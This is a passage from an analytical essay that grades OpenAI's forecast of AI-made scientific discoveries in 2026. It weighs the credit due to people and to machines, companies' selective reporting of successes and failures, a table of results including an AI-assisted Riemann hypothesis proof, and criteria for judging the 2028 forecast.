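Dividing credit between people and machines is harder. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creative ideas behind a discovery, and that their role can shrink to setting the goal and supervising. That describes Epoch AI's fixed-budget run well, but it fits the Riemann proof less well because Alpöge guided the approach for months. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's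 president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Credit matters less for the forecast, since OpenAI's post also counts systems that help people make discoveries. But it matters for costs, because if a result needs both $4,000 of tokens and months of an expert's time, cheaper tokens will hardly change the total.

### What the announcements leave out

Tao described several problems with this evidence in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much they spent or how much humans helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows when AI first became able to solve them.

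There are a few exceptions. OpenAI published all its First Proof attempts, and Anthropic said that Claude had failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August. But such disclosures are voluntary, and a company is most likely to make them when it also has a success to report.

Many of the people behind the year's best-known results work at AI companies. Lupsasca, Chandrasekaran and Alpöge are employees, and Craig is a visitor. They can use unreleased models and far more computing power than a university would pay for. Scientists elsewhere will probably make fewer discoveries until similar models go on sale and become cheap enough to run for days.

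The fixed-budget run corrects most of these faults but has its own limits. It probably understates what models can do because it requires a Lean proof. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, because the standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on. The benchmark also tests only whether AI can solve problems that someone else has chosen, and in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.

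### Grading the forecast

If small discoveries must be new and checked, and major ones must also change their field, the main cases come out as follows:

| Result | What people did | Check so far | Known cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon result | Chose the problem, checked and wrote up the answer | Its authors, by hand | 12-hour run for the proof | Small |
| Two Erdős conjectures | Chose and formalized the problems | Lean | About $10,000 each, with failures | Small |
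| Navier–Stokes | Chose the problem and steered the agents | Lean | Millions of dollars | Possibly major |
| Riemann hypothesis | Chose the problem and guided the approach | Lean, with outside certification | | Major in mathematics |
| Quantum gravity preprint | Set the assumptions and judged the results | None that settles it | 400 million tokens | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | Ran the laboratory | Disputed novelty | 950 agents for 21 hours | Disputed |
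| Leads on brain disease | Set up the analysis | Experiments still needed | Thousands of agents | Not yet a discovery |

The forecast for 2026 was correct. The gluon result met it early in the year, if close collaboration with experts is allowed. By September, the results on the two Erdős conjectures had met a stricter standard, which requires the AI to work alone on a problem chosen by an outsider, with an independent check. The forecast would have failed only if it had required an experimentally confirmed discovery in the natural sciences, a condition OpenAI never set.

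AI has also helped make small discoveries outside mathematics. The historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the likely author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, then confirmed the match from the handwriting (IO+).

OpenAI deserves only modest credit for being right, because AlphaEvolve and the GPT-5 experiments suggest that AI could already make very small discoveries when the company published its forecast. The forecast also badly underestimated later progress in mathematics. Altman's offhand guess that 2026 might bring some very large discoveries was closer.

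### Has AI already made a major discovery?

The first objection is that mathematicians learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which most of them already believed, without learning why. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was excited by the proof but noted that nobody yet fully understands it. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement for helicopters but would have nothing to do with mountaineering.

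The Riemann hypothesis also has no immediate practical use. The Navier–Stokes proof involves a specially constructed force, so it is unlikely to change how engineers calculate airflow over a wing. Outside mathematics, none of the year's results has changed a field.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes number theory at once, because it confirms the many results that mathematicians have proved on the assumption that the hypothesis holds (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Kit Yates calls the proof perhaps the most momentous event in modern mathematics (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). People can also study a proof after a machine has found it, as Bloom did with Erdős's problem from 1931.

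I find the reply convincing for mathematics. A proof that turns conditional results into theorems has changed its field, even if nobody can explain it yet. The change will be much larger if the generalized version is also correct, because so many results depend on it. Cheng's objection is a good reason not to conclude that AI has replaced mathematicians, but it doesn't make the result minor.

### What would settle the forecast for 2028

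If the Riemann proof counts, OpenAI's expectation of "more significant discoveries" from 2028 has come true in mathematics about a year early. We don't yet know whether it will also come true in the natural sciences. A fair test needs a closing date, such as the end of 2028.

By then, the forecast would be confirmed for the natural sciences if AI had supplied the central idea for a result that an independent laboratory had reproduced and other groups were relying on in their own research. Anthropic's enzyme system could qualify if outside biologists found out what it does and turned it into a useful tool. One of OpenAI's leads on brain disease could qualify if experiments confirmed the mechanism and other laboratories began to use it to look for treatments. A better quantum gravity preprint would still need a prediction that someone had tested.

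If no result met that standard by the end of 2028, the forecast would have failed outside mathematics. To make the grading fair, biologists could follow Bloom's example by publishing a list of important open questions in advance, giving each model the same budget for analysis and experiments, and reporting every failure.
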